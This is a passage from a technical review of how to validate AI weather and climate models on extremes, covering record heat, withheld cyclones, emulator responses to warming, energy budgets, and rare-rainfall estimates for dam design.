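| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

ECMWF's raw ensemble gave zero probability to about two in five of the records that occurred. This column counts only the days on which a record was broken, so it doesn't penalize forecasting too many records. The corrected ensemble does forecast too many, as the last column shows, which is partly why it does as well as WeatherNext 2 on this measure. WeatherNext 2 also had 64 members against ECMWF's 50, and a larger ensemble has more chances to include an extreme value. The Brier scores adjust for ensemble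 size.

The last column measures part of tail calibration, the reliability of a forecast's probabilities for extremes. It is the number of records observed divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of a record over all cases, so a value of 1.48 means that records occurred 48% more often than forecast. Tail calibration also requires that, when a record is broken, the excess over the old record falls equally often in each tenth of the forecast's probability distribution for the excess. Both AI ensembles came close to this.

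The 24% holds only against ECMWF's analysis, to which Google had tuned both AI models. Against ERA5, ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score on record heat at 72 hours, while the AI ensembles were still ahead at 84 hours. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for station records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. The station test is the most relevant to a warning agency, and every model did worse on it. About half of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for ECMWF's.

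One year of data on one variable cannot show whether the models can extrapolate. ECMWF has since increased its ensemble's resolution. Van Velthoven and colleagues also note that the WeatherNext 2 version in the public archive for 2022 was trained on data through 2021. A temperature that broke the 1979–2017 record may therefore have been less extreme than one from 2019 in the model's training data.

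### Records broken by a wide margin

Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided that overlap by defining records over 1979–2021 and testing on 2022 weather. They compared four AI ensembles (WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and a small version of GenCast) with ECMWF's ensemble. They then moved the threshold further beyond the record in steps, measured in standard deviations of the yearly extremes at that place and month. Two steps out, the threshold captures only records broken by a wide margin.

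For heat, the AI models' advantage over ECMWF's ensemble grew with the margin above the old record. Two days ahead, their threshold-weighted CRPS was 18% to 34% better at the old record and 55% to 62% better two steps beyond it. Ten days ahead, the advantage rose from 2–10% to 26–46%. For wind, ArchesWeatherGen beat ECMWF's ensemble throughout, but ten days ahead and two steps beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were about 5% worse than the ensemble. The small GenCast was worse at every margin.

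WeatherNext 2's growing advantage for heat is weak evidence that it can extrapolate. At the old record, about 99% of its improvement two days ahead came from cases in which no record occurred. Two steps beyond the old record, records occurred in only 28 combinations of grid cell and time. On those 28, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than that of ECMWF's ensemble. ECMWF's ensemble scored worse overall because its probabilities added up to 8.3 times as many such records as ERA5 contains. Fewer false alarms help an agency keep public trust in its warnings. Part of ECMWF's excess may arise because the thresholds come from ERA5, and ECMWF's newer model has a slightly different climate.

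The cold records are better evidence of skill beyond the old limits. Two steps out, WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted CRPS over 203 cases was 0.38 °C, against 0.74 °C for ECMWF's ensemble. Many of these cases probably belong to the same few cold spells, so there are far fewer independent tests.

These results do not apply to a deterministic model with noise added. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) turned GraphCast, FuXi and another deterministic model into 50-member ensembles by slightly altering the starting state. This narrowed but did not close the gap with models designed to produce ensembles. The choice of model mattered more than the method of altering the starting state, and all the models handled extreme heat better than extreme rain.

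### Removing extremes from the training data

Forecasting a local record doesn't necessarily show that a global model can forecast conditions outside its training data, because a record temperature in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and the model is trained on data from both. A stricter test removes a whole class of events from the training data and then checks whether the model can forecast them.

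In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, by removing strong storms from its training data. They deleted every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which removes roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. To check whether any failure came from having less training data, they trained a control on an equally small dataset that kept all the strong storms. Two further datasets left out strong storms from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic. They trained five networks, from different random starting points, on each of these four datasets and on the full one.

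One study tested networks trained with and without strong storms on 20 Category 5 storms, whose pressure in ERA5 falls below 970 hPa. The networks trained with strong storms forecast the deepening fairly well, while the others barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, these other networks predicted that it would weaken. A public agency would have received a forecast of a moderate storm, with nothing to mark it as unreliable.

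The usual tests did not detect this failure. The networks trained without strong storms matched the others in global accuracy and in forecasting weaker cyclones and the paths of Category 5 storms, and differed only in their forecasts of intensity.

Removing strong storms in only one ocean from the training data harmed the forecasts much less. The networks still forecast many storms there below 970 hPa, apparently because they had learned from the other ocean. Winter storms outside the tropics stayed in the training data, and many had equally low pressure, but they did not help in the same way. They draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw it from condensing moisture, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two kinds of storm. A validator therefore cannot tell from the range of one variable whether an event is out-of-distribution.

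The experiment covers one older deterministic model. Sun and colleagues expect the findings to apply to other models but have not shown this. Repeating the experiment for newer models takes a lot of computing. Training each FourCastNet network took about seven days on four graphics processors, so the 25 networks needed about 700 processor-days.

The storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 provided a simpler test. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that 12-hour rainfall in ERA5, averaged over a 100 km square around the city, reached 60 mm, compared with a maximum of 33 mm in the training data for that area. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model AIFS both forecast more than 50 mm. FuXi forecast about 25 mm five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead.

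The models may have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai, or they may have learned from equally strong storms of the same kind elsewhere, which the researchers call translocation. To separate the two, the researchers continued GraphCast's training after capping the rain from similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm per 12 hours and leaving the local data unchanged. The new version forecast only slightly more than 30 mm for Dubai, although it still predicted the winds and pressure correctly. The original GraphCast had therefore depended on storms from other regions.

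This is weaker evidence than the cyclone experiment, because capping the rain teaches the network that such storms never produce more than 30 mm. A network that had simply never seen a heavier storm might have forecast somewhat more. The Dubai study also found that GraphCast underestimates extremes within its training range. It forecast 30 to 60 mm five days ahead for the five heaviest comparable storms in its test years, which produced about 90 to 100 mm, even though its training data included a comparable storm of 126 mm.

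All of these rainfall figures are averages from ERA5, but planners need to know how much rain falls on the ground. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports 24-hour totals of 144 mm at Dubai Airport and 259.5 mm at the wettest station.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a generative model trained without 96 of the longest and most intense storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey. Given the opening rainfall of each period and an instruction to produce an extreme storm, the model generated storms as long and intense as the ones left out. This result does not show that the model gives such storms the right probability, which the dam engineer needs.

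### Hurricanes

Validation results for tropical cyclones depend on which quantity is tested. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed comparisons. AI models consistently forecast the paths of cyclones well, but physics-based models tended to do better on their intensity. The large-scale winds that steer a cyclone are common, so the training data contain many examples of them. The strongest winds occupy a small area near the centre, so a coarse grid and an averaging loss function both smooth them out, and ERA5 also underestimates them.

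The review left out work that had not yet passed peer review, and most of its studies concern deterministic models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ensembles on cyclones from 2025, the year US hurricane forecasters began using AI models. It scored each forecast path by turning the members' predicted positions into a probability map and checking how much probability lay at the storm's true position. FGN, the design behind WeatherNext 2, did better than ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms, and GenCast did better on 78%. If the storms are independent, a sample of this size implies that FGN would do better on between about 77% and 96% of storms in the long run.

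Both AI models still underestimated peak winds, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. Tuning the AI models on ECMWF's analysis, which has stronger cyclone winds than ERA5, did not remove the bias. A forecaster could take a cyclone's path from an AI ensemble and its strength from a physics-based one, or correct the AI winds statistically. Messori and colleagues found that combining machine learning with physics gave some of the largest and most consistent gains.

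The cyclone test also selects on outcomes. Chalumeau and colleagues included only storms that reached hurricane force, and scored only ensemble members in which their software found the storm, so the test would not penalize a model for predicting hurricanes that never formed. They point out that testing the probability of a storm forming would require cases in which none did.

### A protocol for testing extremes

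The steps below use a heat warning as the example. They apply equally to wind or rain, though there will be fewer usable events.

1. **Set the thresholds before looking at the test data.** Take the record for each place, month and hour from all the data the model has learned from, including any used for fine-tuning. Add thresholds further out, measured in local standard deviations.

2. **Look for similar events elsewhere.** Search the whole training set for weather of the same physical kind and strength. If Spain supplies plenty of examples of a heatwave that would be new to Belgium, a good forecast for Belgium shows transfer between regions, and the model may still fail on heat that is new everywhere.

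3. **Score every case.** Use the Brier score and the threshold-weighted CRPS over all days, whether or not a record fell, and compare the model with the corrected forecast that the agency already issues. Report errors on record days separately, as a description of those days and not as the basis for ranking models.

4. **Change the reference.** Score all models against ERA5, then all of them against an operational analysis, then against weather stations. If the ranking changes, the stations should count most, because people live with the local temperature and not the average over a grid cell.

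5. **Separate the sources of improvement.** Calculate how much comes from days with a record and how much from days without one. Count heatwaves instead of grid cells, and resample blocks of consecutive days to get an uncertainty interval, as Wessel and colleagues did with five-day blocks.

6. **Check tail calibration.** Divide the records observed by the records forecast, and check the sizes of the excesses. Do this for each region as well as globally, since too many forecast records in one region can cancel too few in another.

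7. **Withhold the worst events and retrain.** Remove the strongest heatwaves everywhere, train again, and compare the result with a control that lost the same amount of data at random. If retraining the full model costs too much, a smaller version of the same design gives some indication.

8. **Test the decision itself.** An agency that loses 20 times as much from a missed heatwave as it spends on a warning should warn at any probability above 5%. With 50 members that means three of them. At that setting, count the missed records and the false alarms. Messori and colleagues cite a study in which the better choice between HRES and AIFS changed with this ratio: HRES was worth more where protection was cheap relative to the loss, and AIFS where it was expensive.

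## Testing climate emulators on warming outside their training data

Weather models can learn from similar events elsewhere, but a climate emulator can do this much less when projecting the 2080s, because the whole planet will be warmer than in any year it learned from. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) compared the joint distribution of monthly temperature, rainfall, moisture and upper-air pressure in ERA5 for 1979–1988 with later periods, and found stronger evidence of a difference as the gap widened. Climate projection is therefore always an out-of-distribution task. The observations needed to check a projection will also arrive decades after an engineer has used it to build a spillway.

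Most individual values in a warmer climate have occurred somewhere before. Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, examined a simulated ocean around the time carbon dioxide had doubled. In any region, at most 0.7% of its temperatures and salinities lay outside the range of the pre-industrial simulation. Much of the difficulty lies in new combinations, such as a warm sea under an atmosphere with an unfamiliar level of carbon dioxide. Validators have several substitutes for the missing observations:

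| Test | Compared with | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recent years kept out of training | Reanalysis | Warming of several degrees |
| Sea surface 2 K or 4 K warmer | Physics-based models and theory | Whether those models are right |
| Carbon dioxide quadrupled at once | The simulator behind the emulator | Errors that the simulator shares |
| Training on winter, testing on summer | Reanalysis or simulator output | The response to carbon dioxide |
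| The climate of 6,000 years ago | A simulator | Conditions warmer than the training data |
| Runs lasting centuries | The simulator, and budgets of mass, water and energy | Whether a steady climate is the correct one |

### AIMIP Phase 1

Henn and colleagues collected eight models from six groups. The rules limited training to ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014 and set aside 2015–2024 for testing, although DLESyM's training ran 18 months into the test period. Each model simulated late 1978 to 2024 five times, using observed sea temperatures and sea ice. The physics-based reference was a single run of CM4, a NOAA climate model.

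Most emulators matched ERA5's average climate more closely than CM4 did. This is weak evidence of better physics, because the emulators had learned from ERA5 and nobody had tuned CM4 to it. A referee's report, *Reviewer Comments on “AIMIP Phase 1”*, makes the same objection. Errors generally grew in the test period, when most emulators were too cold. For most variables other than rain, the emulators' day-to-day variability was typically 2–10% too small. All but one of the models that predicted rain made it vary too much over most wet regions.

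Most emulators reproduced the direction of the 1979–2014 trends but tended to underestimate their size. In 2015–2024, NeuralGCM, DLESyM and the two ArchesWeather models reproduced the extra warming in ERA5 better than ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5 did. ACE2.1 probably did worse because it was not allowed to use carbon dioxide as an input, since an earlier version that had this input reproduced the warming.

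Ten years is a short time for measuring a trend. If annual temperatures scatter around the trend by 0.1 K, a slope fitted to ten of them has a standard error of 0.11 K per decade, about half the recent rate of warming. Over 36 years the standard error falls to 0.016 K per decade. The emulators receive the same sea temperatures as ERA5, so some of the scatter cancels when the two are compared, but the referee was right to ask for confidence intervals.

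The emulators differed far more when the organisers raised the sea surface temperature everywhere by 2 K or 4 K. Physics-based models agree that land then warms more than the ocean, mainly because dry surfaces cannot shed extra heat by evaporating water. The air temperature responses fell into three groups:

| Response to a warmer sea | Models |
|---|---|
| Ocean air warms by about the imposed amount, and land warms more | NeuralGCM, DLESyM |
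| Warming is general, with no extra warming over land | ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen |
| Ocean air warms too little, and land cools | ACE2.1, cBottle, MD-1.5 |

Part of this spread may come from how developers prepare the input. Sea surface temperature does not exist over land, so many fill the land cells with a constant. Guan, Arcomano and colleagues (2025), in *LUCIE-3D*, used 270 K and found that their emulator cooled the northern continents when the sea warmed. They attributed this to the sharp temperature jump at the coasts. After they smoothed it and retrained the network, the land warmed, though still by too little. This cannot explain every failure in AIMIP, because ACE2.1 needs no fill values and its land cooled anyway. A validator should still record what input each network received, since the "+4 K" input was not the same for all of them.

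### Three emulators against a physical model

Zhang and Merlis (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models to Uniform Sea Surface Temperature Warming*, had already run a similar, more detailed test. They compared ACE2, NeuralGCM and cBottle with AM4, a physics-based atmospheric model. cBottle is a diffusion model that generates each weather map from the sea temperatures without using the previous map. Each model ran for ten years with normal sea temperatures and ten years with the sea 2 K warmer.

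ACE2 warmed some land areas and cooled others. cBottle warmed the land too little, and its air warmed by less than the imposed 2 K even over the ocean. NeuralGCM reproduced the extra warming over land.

cBottle also failed a test of the planet's energy balance. Let N be the sunlight the planet absorbs minus the heat it radiates to space, and let λ be the change in N per kelvin of warming. If nothing else disturbs the climate, a small initial warming T₀ develops over time t as

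T(t) = T₀ e^{λt/C}

where C is the heat capacity of the ocean and atmosphere. In a stable climate λ is negative, because a warmer planet radiates more heat, and the disturbance dies away. In cBottle, absorbed sunlight increased by more than outgoing heat, so λ was positive and the warming would run away. The simulation itself showed no sign of this, because Zhang and Merlis had fixed the sea temperature. A stable run over a prescribed ocean therefore gives no assurance about an emulator that somebody later connects to an ocean that can warm.

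Warming only patches of the sea made cBottle's energy balance respond in the stable direction. Patchy warming resembles El Niño events, which are in the training data, whereas uniform warming has no precedent there. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues criticise uniform warming as unrealistic, since real warming varies from place to place. The criticism is fair if the aim is to predict the size of future errors, but here the uniform test exposed a fault that the patch test missed.

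The emulators did best on rainfall. All three reproduced the increase of about 3% per kelvin in global rainfall that physics-based models give. Extreme tropical rain (the 99.9th percentile of daily totals) rose by 3.1% per kelvin in ACE2, 3.8% in NeuralGCM and 4.5% in cBottle, compared with 4.6% in AM4. For a day that now brings 200 mm, 2 K of warming would add about 12 mm according to ACE2 and 18 mm according to AM4.

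Agreement on rainfall comes partly from errors that cancel. Tropical rain becomes heavy once the air column holds more than about 50 mm of water vapour, and this threshold should rise with warming. In the emulators it generally rose too little, which produces too much rain, but rain at the very highest humidities also increased too little. These two errors may not cancel at 4 K of warming. The 99.9th percentile of daily rainfall is also exceeded about once in three years, so agreement there is little evidence about the rarer storms that matter for a dam.

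### Does a physical core explain NeuralGCM's results?

NeuralGCM's physical solver keeps winds and temperatures consistent with each other in any climate. When the upper air warms more over the tropics than nearer the poles, the high-altitude westerly winds have to strengthen. Both changes appeared in NeuralGCM and AM4 but not in ACE2 or cBottle, whose wind changes had no clear relation to their temperature changes. Air motion also evens out temperatures high above the tropics, which helps carry warming from ocean to land.

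The comparison does not isolate the effect of the physical core, however, because NeuralGCM also differs in its training, as Zhang and Merlis acknowledge, and in its coarser grid. NeuralGCM cooled the stratosphere too much and warmed the poles too little. DLESyM, which has no physical core, matched CM4's land warming fairly well in AIMIP, and an ACE2 model trained on simulations of several climates also warmed the land more than the sea. The evidence from the two studies is less independent than it looks, because both compared the emulators with essentially the same physical model (CM4's atmosphere is AM4).

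A cleaner experiment would be to train networks with and without a core on one simulator's present climate, then compare both with the same simulator's warmer runs. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) recommends this kind of test for questions about network design, because the right answer is then known.

### Quadrupling carbon dioxide at once

Such a test revealed the clearest failure, in the emulator *ACE2-SOM*. Its training data came from a physics-based model, SHiELD, after the climate had settled at one, two and four times the recent carbon dioxide level. The emulator was connected to a slab ocean, a layer of water that stores heat but has no currents. It was accurate at three times the recent level, which was not in its training data, but failed when the carbon dioxide in a settled climate was quadrupled in a single step.

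In SHiELD, the stratosphere cooled from about 222.5 K to 215 K over about 60 days, while the lower atmosphere warmed gradually with the ocean. In the emulator, the stratosphere reached its final state in less than 15 days and the lower atmosphere in roughly 90 days. The training data paired each carbon dioxide level with its own equilibrium climate, so the network had learned to map the level directly to that climate.

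The emulator did not conserve energy. The water vapour in its atmosphere rose by almost 10 mm, or 10 kg per square metre, in 90 days. Evaporating that much water takes about 25 million joules per square metre, an average of 3.2 W/m² over the period, and warming the air took additional energy. The emulator's own energy flows into the atmosphere did not add up to the total required. Ocean temperature, which a reviewer would probably plot first, rose at a realistic rate because the slab's heat capacity limited its warming.

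ACE2-SOM adjusts its rainfall at each step to balance the atmosphere's water budget. When vapour increased suddenly, this safeguard kept the budget exactly balanced but made the rainfall much less accurate. It cut global rainfall by almost 1 mm per day, roughly ten times the drop in SHiELD.

The developers fixed the fault mainly with new training data. They ran nine five-year SHiELD simulations, warming the sea by 1 K per year and resetting carbon dioxide every 30 days to a random level between a quarter of the recent level and 16 times it. An emulator trained on 90 simulated years, a third of them from these runs, followed the abrupt change closely. With the sea 4 K warmer, its global root-mean-square error in near-surface air temperature was 0.22 K. Forcing the emulator to conserve energy, without the new data, slowed the false jump, but ten years after the quadrupling that version had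 still not reached the correct climate.

A milder version of this test holds carbon dioxide constant, but its results are easy to misread. Guan and colleagues ran LUCIE-3D for 40 years with carbon dioxide fixed at its 1981 level, and the surface warming trend fell from 0.20 K per decade to about zero. They took this as a sign that the network had learned the effect of carbon dioxide rather than memorised the trend. They got almost the same result, 0.013 K per decade, from a version that also received sea temperatures. If those temperatures followed the record, this result is a failure, because a warming sea should heat the air above it and the land nearby whatever the carbon dioxide level. The network's warming apparently came almost entirely from its carbon dioxide input.

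### Seasons as a stand-in for warming

Simulating future climates to test an emulator is too expensive for many groups. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues propose using the seasons instead, because summer air is warmer and wetter than winter air but obeys the same physics. A developer trains the emulator on winter and tests it on summer, using existing data.

To check whether a seasonal test can predict errors under climate change, researchers trained up to 200 small networks to estimate monthly rainfall from temperature, moisture and upper-air pressure. They trained each design on the cool season and tested it on the warm one, then trained it again on 1979–1988 and tested it on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, designs with smaller errors in the seasonal test also had significantly smaller errors in the later years. The relationship was unreliable where climate change had shifted the data only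 slightly. The study also covers only the warming that has already happened, so it does not show that the seasonal test predicts errors at 4 K of warming.

Some seasons are harder to predict than others, and a raw comparison would confuse that with poor generalisation. The researchers therefore divide the error of a model trained on season i and tested on season j by the error of the same kind of model trained on season j:

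e(i, j) = L(f_i, j) / L(f_j, j)

If a winter-trained network has an error of 0.6 in summer and a summer-trained one has 0.4, the ratio of their errors is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means that the winter-trained network is as accurate in summer as the summer-trained one.

They applied this to 336 networks that represent clouds and other small-scale processes inside a climate model. The ratio generally rose as the test season became less like the training season, across regions and network designs. These networks do the same kind of job as the learned part of NeuralGCM, so keeping a physical core does not remove the problem. For radiation at the surface, a set of physical formulas with 38 adjustable parameters degraded least in other seasons but was the least accurate in its training season. Separate networks for clear and cloudy skies ranked in between on both measures.

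The seasonal test is best used to reject emulators. An emulator could pass and still jump straight to its final state when carbon dioxide quadruples, because carbon dioxide hardly changes between winter and summer. It could also fail for reasons that have little to do with warming, because sunlight changes a great deal between seasons.

### The ocean of 6,000 years ago

In the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, the Earth's orbit distributed sunlight differently across the seasons, while carbon dioxide was close to its pre-industrial level. Subel and Zanna trained an ocean emulator on a pre-industrial simulation and then drove it with the winds and heat flows from a mid-Holocene simulation. At most 0.01% of the simulated temperatures and salinities in any region fell outside the training range, so the test checks whether an emulator responds correctly to a new pattern of forcing before it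 is tested on new extremes.

The emulator reproduced the pattern of change better than its size. For the change in the Pacific's seasonal temperature range down to 500 m, the correlation with the simulator was 0.87, but the amplitude was only 66% of the simulator's. When the researchers used a separate emulator for each climate, the amplitude was 103% of the simulator's, so the underestimate came from moving to a new climate. An emulator that gets the pattern right but makes the changes a third too small could be more dangerous for a planner than one that is obviously wrong.

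They also checked how much of the emulator's skill a simpler method could match. The heat flows they supplied already contain information about the ocean's surface, because the simulator calculated them from it. A linear rule applied to each column of water reproduced the El Niño index with a correlation of 0.90, so the emulator's score above 0.98 is little evidence that it had learned how the ocean moves. The results for seasonal change below the surface are better evidence, because the linear rule's correlation there was 0.13 and a network with no memory of the ocean's state reached 0.27.

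Further training sometimes made the response worse even when the usual error scores did not. Subel and Zanna report results for their pre-industrial emulator from early in training, before this decline, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. Their mid-Holocene data also come from a simulator. The real evidence from that period is indirect traces such as sediments, which are far too sparse to test an emulator month by month.

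### Drift and conservation in long runs

An emulator must also remain stable for as long as its users need it. Many AI weather models drift away from a realistic climate or break down after several months, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026). *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) argues that every step-by-step emulator eventually diverges on hard problems, and advises matching the length of the run to the need. DLESyM, however, ran for 1,000 years with almost no global drift, according to *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (2026).

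Stability can depend on small details of the set-up. Zhang and Merlis found that NeuralGCM broke down when they added 2 K to the sea temperatures they had used for ACE2, but ran for ten years from a slightly different baseline. The version that predicts rain also drifted and eventually failed on their Nvidia processors, so they moved the runs to Google's. Pallotta, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *A PMP-inspired Evaluation Framework for Assessing Deep-Learning Earth System Models*, obtained ten stable runs from ACE2 and, after fixing the global average of the logarithm of surface pressure, ten from the original NeuralGCM. Of two newer NeuralGCM versions, one produced three runs that lasted to the end of 2014 and the other produced none. A validator should report every run attempted, because averaging only the runs that finished makes an emulator look more reliable than it is.

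An emulator can behave normally for centuries before it fails, so even a long test run may not reveal the problem. The ACE emulator trained on the random carbon dioxide runs simulated 1,000 years without trouble in three of four climates. In year 506 of the fourth run, stratospheric water vapour fell to nearly zero within a year, and the global temperature then rose by 1.6 K over about eight years. The developers have not found the cause.

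A stable emulator can still respond incorrectly. ACE2-SOM ran for 1,000 years in all four climates but failed the abrupt carbon dioxide test. *Stable probabilistic emulation of partially observed dynamical systems* (2026) presents an emulator with a mathematical proof of stability, and warns that stable runs with accurate long-term statistics can still be physically wrong.

Validators can catch some of these faults by checking three budgets at every step. The total mass of dry air should stay constant. The change in atmospheric water should equal evaporation minus rain and snow. The change in the atmosphere's energy should equal the net flow of energy through its top and bottom. The energy budget needs particular care because an unexplained gain of 1 W/m² would warm the whole atmosphere by about 3 K in a year if nothing removed it.

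The right target for the energy budget is the simulator's own imbalance, which may not be zero. SHiELD has about 1.13 W/m² of heating that its recorded energy flows do not explain. ACE's developers include this amount, H, when they correct the emulator's temperature after each step of length Δt:

δT = [Δt (F + H) − ΔE] / C_a

F is the net energy flow into the atmosphere, ΔE is the emulator's predicted change in atmospheric energy, and C_a is the atmosphere's heat capacity. The correction adds the same δT everywhere, so the global budget always balances, even if the emulator put the heat in the wrong place.

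A balanced budget is therefore not evidence of quality in an emulator that corrects itself. The validator should record the size of δT and the matching rainfall adjustment before the program applies them. If the corrections grow during a run, or jump when conditions change, the network's uncorrected output is moving away from the physics it was trained to reproduce.

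## Estimating once-in-10,000-year rainfall for dams and nuclear plants

For more than 75 years, US engineers have designed high-hazard dams and nuclear plants to withstand the flood from the probable maximum precipitation (PMP), officially defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible over a given area and duration. The country has more than 16,000 such dams and 50 nuclear plants, according to the National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), an expert committee's report for NOAA. The committee proposed replacing the physical maximum with a depth that has an extremely low chance of being exceeded in any year, and estimating that depth from very large sets of simulated years. Surrogates can now generate those years with little computing, but validators have to check whether the rarest storms in them occur as often as they should.

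### How the United States has estimated PMP

The method goes back to a flood in March 1913 that killed more than 600 people in Ohio, Indiana and other states. Engineers in Ohio's Miami valley collected records of extreme storms from around the country and placed them over their river basin, a step called storm transposition. Government meteorologists later added moisture maximization, which multiplies a storm's rainfall by the ratio of the most water vapour possible in the air at that place to the amount present during the storm. If the air held 50 mm of water vapour during a storm that dropped 400 mm, and the local maximum is 65 mm, the estimate becomes 400 × 65/50 = 520 mm. A further factor adjusts for mountains.

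Estimates of probable maximum precipitation (PMP) depend heavily on a few storms and on judgement. In July 1942, 780 mm of rain, measured with a mason jar, fell in 4.5 hours near Smethport, Pennsylvania. PMP across much of the eastern United States depends on how far from Smethport analysts think that storm could have occurred. According to the National Academies, several recent state studies give values 20% to 60% below the federal ones, largely because they assumed a few such storms could not occur as far from where they were observed. National work on PMP stopped in 1999. The method makes no allowance for climate change or statistical uncertainty, and real storms have exceeded some of its estimates. The National Academies committee found no compelling evidence that rainfall has an upper limit.

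### Replacing the maximum with a probability

The new definition specifies a duration, an area, a climate period and a yearly probability, but the committee left agencies to choose the probability. It estimated that existing PMP values have a yearly probability of very roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million. If every high-hazard dam were built to the 1-in-10,000 depth, about two a year would face catastrophic failure, which the committee thought society would probably not accept. A single dam built to that depth would have a 1% chance of seeing it exceeded over a century. The 1-in-10,000-year storm is therefore at the lenient end of what regulators might require.

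In the long run, the committee wants the estimates to come from many physics-based simulations on grids of a few kilometres or finer. It suggested that surrogates could add more simulated years if they produce extreme storms at the right frequency. It recommended that NOAA first run an evaluation project to decide when any model is good enough.

### 10,560 years from a surrogate

Paciorek and Cooley (2025), in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, tried the statistical part of this plan with the version of ACE2 trained on ERA5. They started 12 runs from different dates in 2001, and each run repeated the sea temperatures and other outside conditions of 2001–2022 40 times. Together the runs cover 12 × 22 × 40 = 10,560 simulated years, which is about 18 days of computing on one graphics processor. They analysed daily rain in each grid cell of the contiguous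 United States.

The wettest day in a short stretch of the simulation was generally similar to the wettest in ERA5's 83 years, and longer stretches produced wetter days. The surrogate can therefore produce wetter days at a given place than any in its training data, but this does not show that it produces them as often as they would really occur.

Even 10,560 years are too few to estimate the 1-in-10,000-year depth directly. There is a 35% chance that they include no storm that rare at a given place. With 90% confidence, the true return period of the largest value in the sample (the average time between events at least that large) is between about 3,500 and 200,000 years. Statisticians therefore fit a curve to many of the largest values.

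### Fitting the tail

One method, threshold exceedance, keeps only the days with more rain than a high threshold u. For a high enough threshold, theory gives the chance that such a day also exceeds a larger depth x:

P(X > x | X > u) = [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the spread of the excesses and ξ, the shape parameter, controls the far tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and has no upper limit. If it is zero, the formula becomes an exponential decay. If it is negative, the tail is bounded and rain can never exceed u − σ/ξ. With λ exceedances per year on average, the T-year depth is

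x_T = u + (σ/ξ)[(λT)^ξ − 1]

Paciorek and Cooley mostly used the 499 wettest days in each cell, or about one every 21 years. Suppose the threshold is 150 mm and σ is 20 mm. The shape then matters more the further the curve extends:

| Shape ξ | 1-in-10,000-year depth | 1-in-a-million-year depth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 320 mm | 537 mm | None |
| 0 | 273 mm | 365 mm | None |
| −0.1 | 242 mm | 282 mm | 350 mm |

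The more common method takes the wettest day of each year and fits the generalized extreme value distribution to these annual maxima M:

P(M ≤ x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

where μ sets the location of the curve. It uses one value from every year and needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for short records.

### Why annual maxima were biased upward

Paciorek and Cooley compared threshold fits and annual-maximum fits with rainfall depths counted directly from the simulation. Threshold fits to 499 days or fewer agreed closely with the counts for 1,000-year and 10,000-year rainfall. Fits to annual maxima gave depths that were much too high, especially in the wettest grid cells.

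The theory behind both formulas holds only for values far out in the tail, and a year's wettest day is often not extreme. Half of all annual maxima are below the two-year depth, and many come from ordinary storms. The fitted curve extends the pattern of these storms out to the 10,000-year storm. In the simulation, ξ fell as the threshold rose, so this extrapolation overestimated the extremes. Fits to the wettest day of each 5, 10 or 20 years agreed with the threshold method, so the distribution itself did not cause the bias. Threshold fits had the same bias as the annual maxima when they used as many days as there were years.

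Paciorek and Cooley cite an earlier analysis of 1,750 years from a regional climate model that found the same pattern, so it is not unique to ACE2. Both methods worked for temperature, which has a clearly bounded tail.

A high threshold also removes most of the ordinary storms without anyone having to classify them. Fitting each season separately and combining the results gave nearly the same rainfall depths. But an engineer with 80 years of gauge data can't use a threshold that high, because the record would have only about four days above it.

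### What the bounded tails show

The fitted ξ was negative in 56% of the grid cells, meaning a bounded tail, whereas earlier studies had generally found positive values for rain. The negative values are weak evidence that rainfall has a physical limit, because about half of the estimates would be negative by chance if ξ were zero everywhere. With 499 days and a true ξ near zero, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.045.

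The result suggests a lighter tail than earlier studies found, and Paciorek and Cooley offer two explanations. Earlier researchers had short records, so they had to use low thresholds, which may have raised their estimates. Alternatively, ACE2 may produce too few extreme storms, which would make its rainfall depths dangerously low. The simulation alone cannot show which explanation is right.

### Sampling error and the surrogate's bias

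Sampling error comes from having a limited number of simulated years. With 499 days per cell, the standard error was generally below 15% of the estimated depth, even for the million-year storm, though it was larger for heavy-tailed distributions at that return period. A 200 mm estimate with a 15% standard error has a 95% interval of about 140 to 260 mm. The true interval may be somewhat wider, because the calculation treated neighbouring days as independent. Halving the standard error requires four times as many simulated years.

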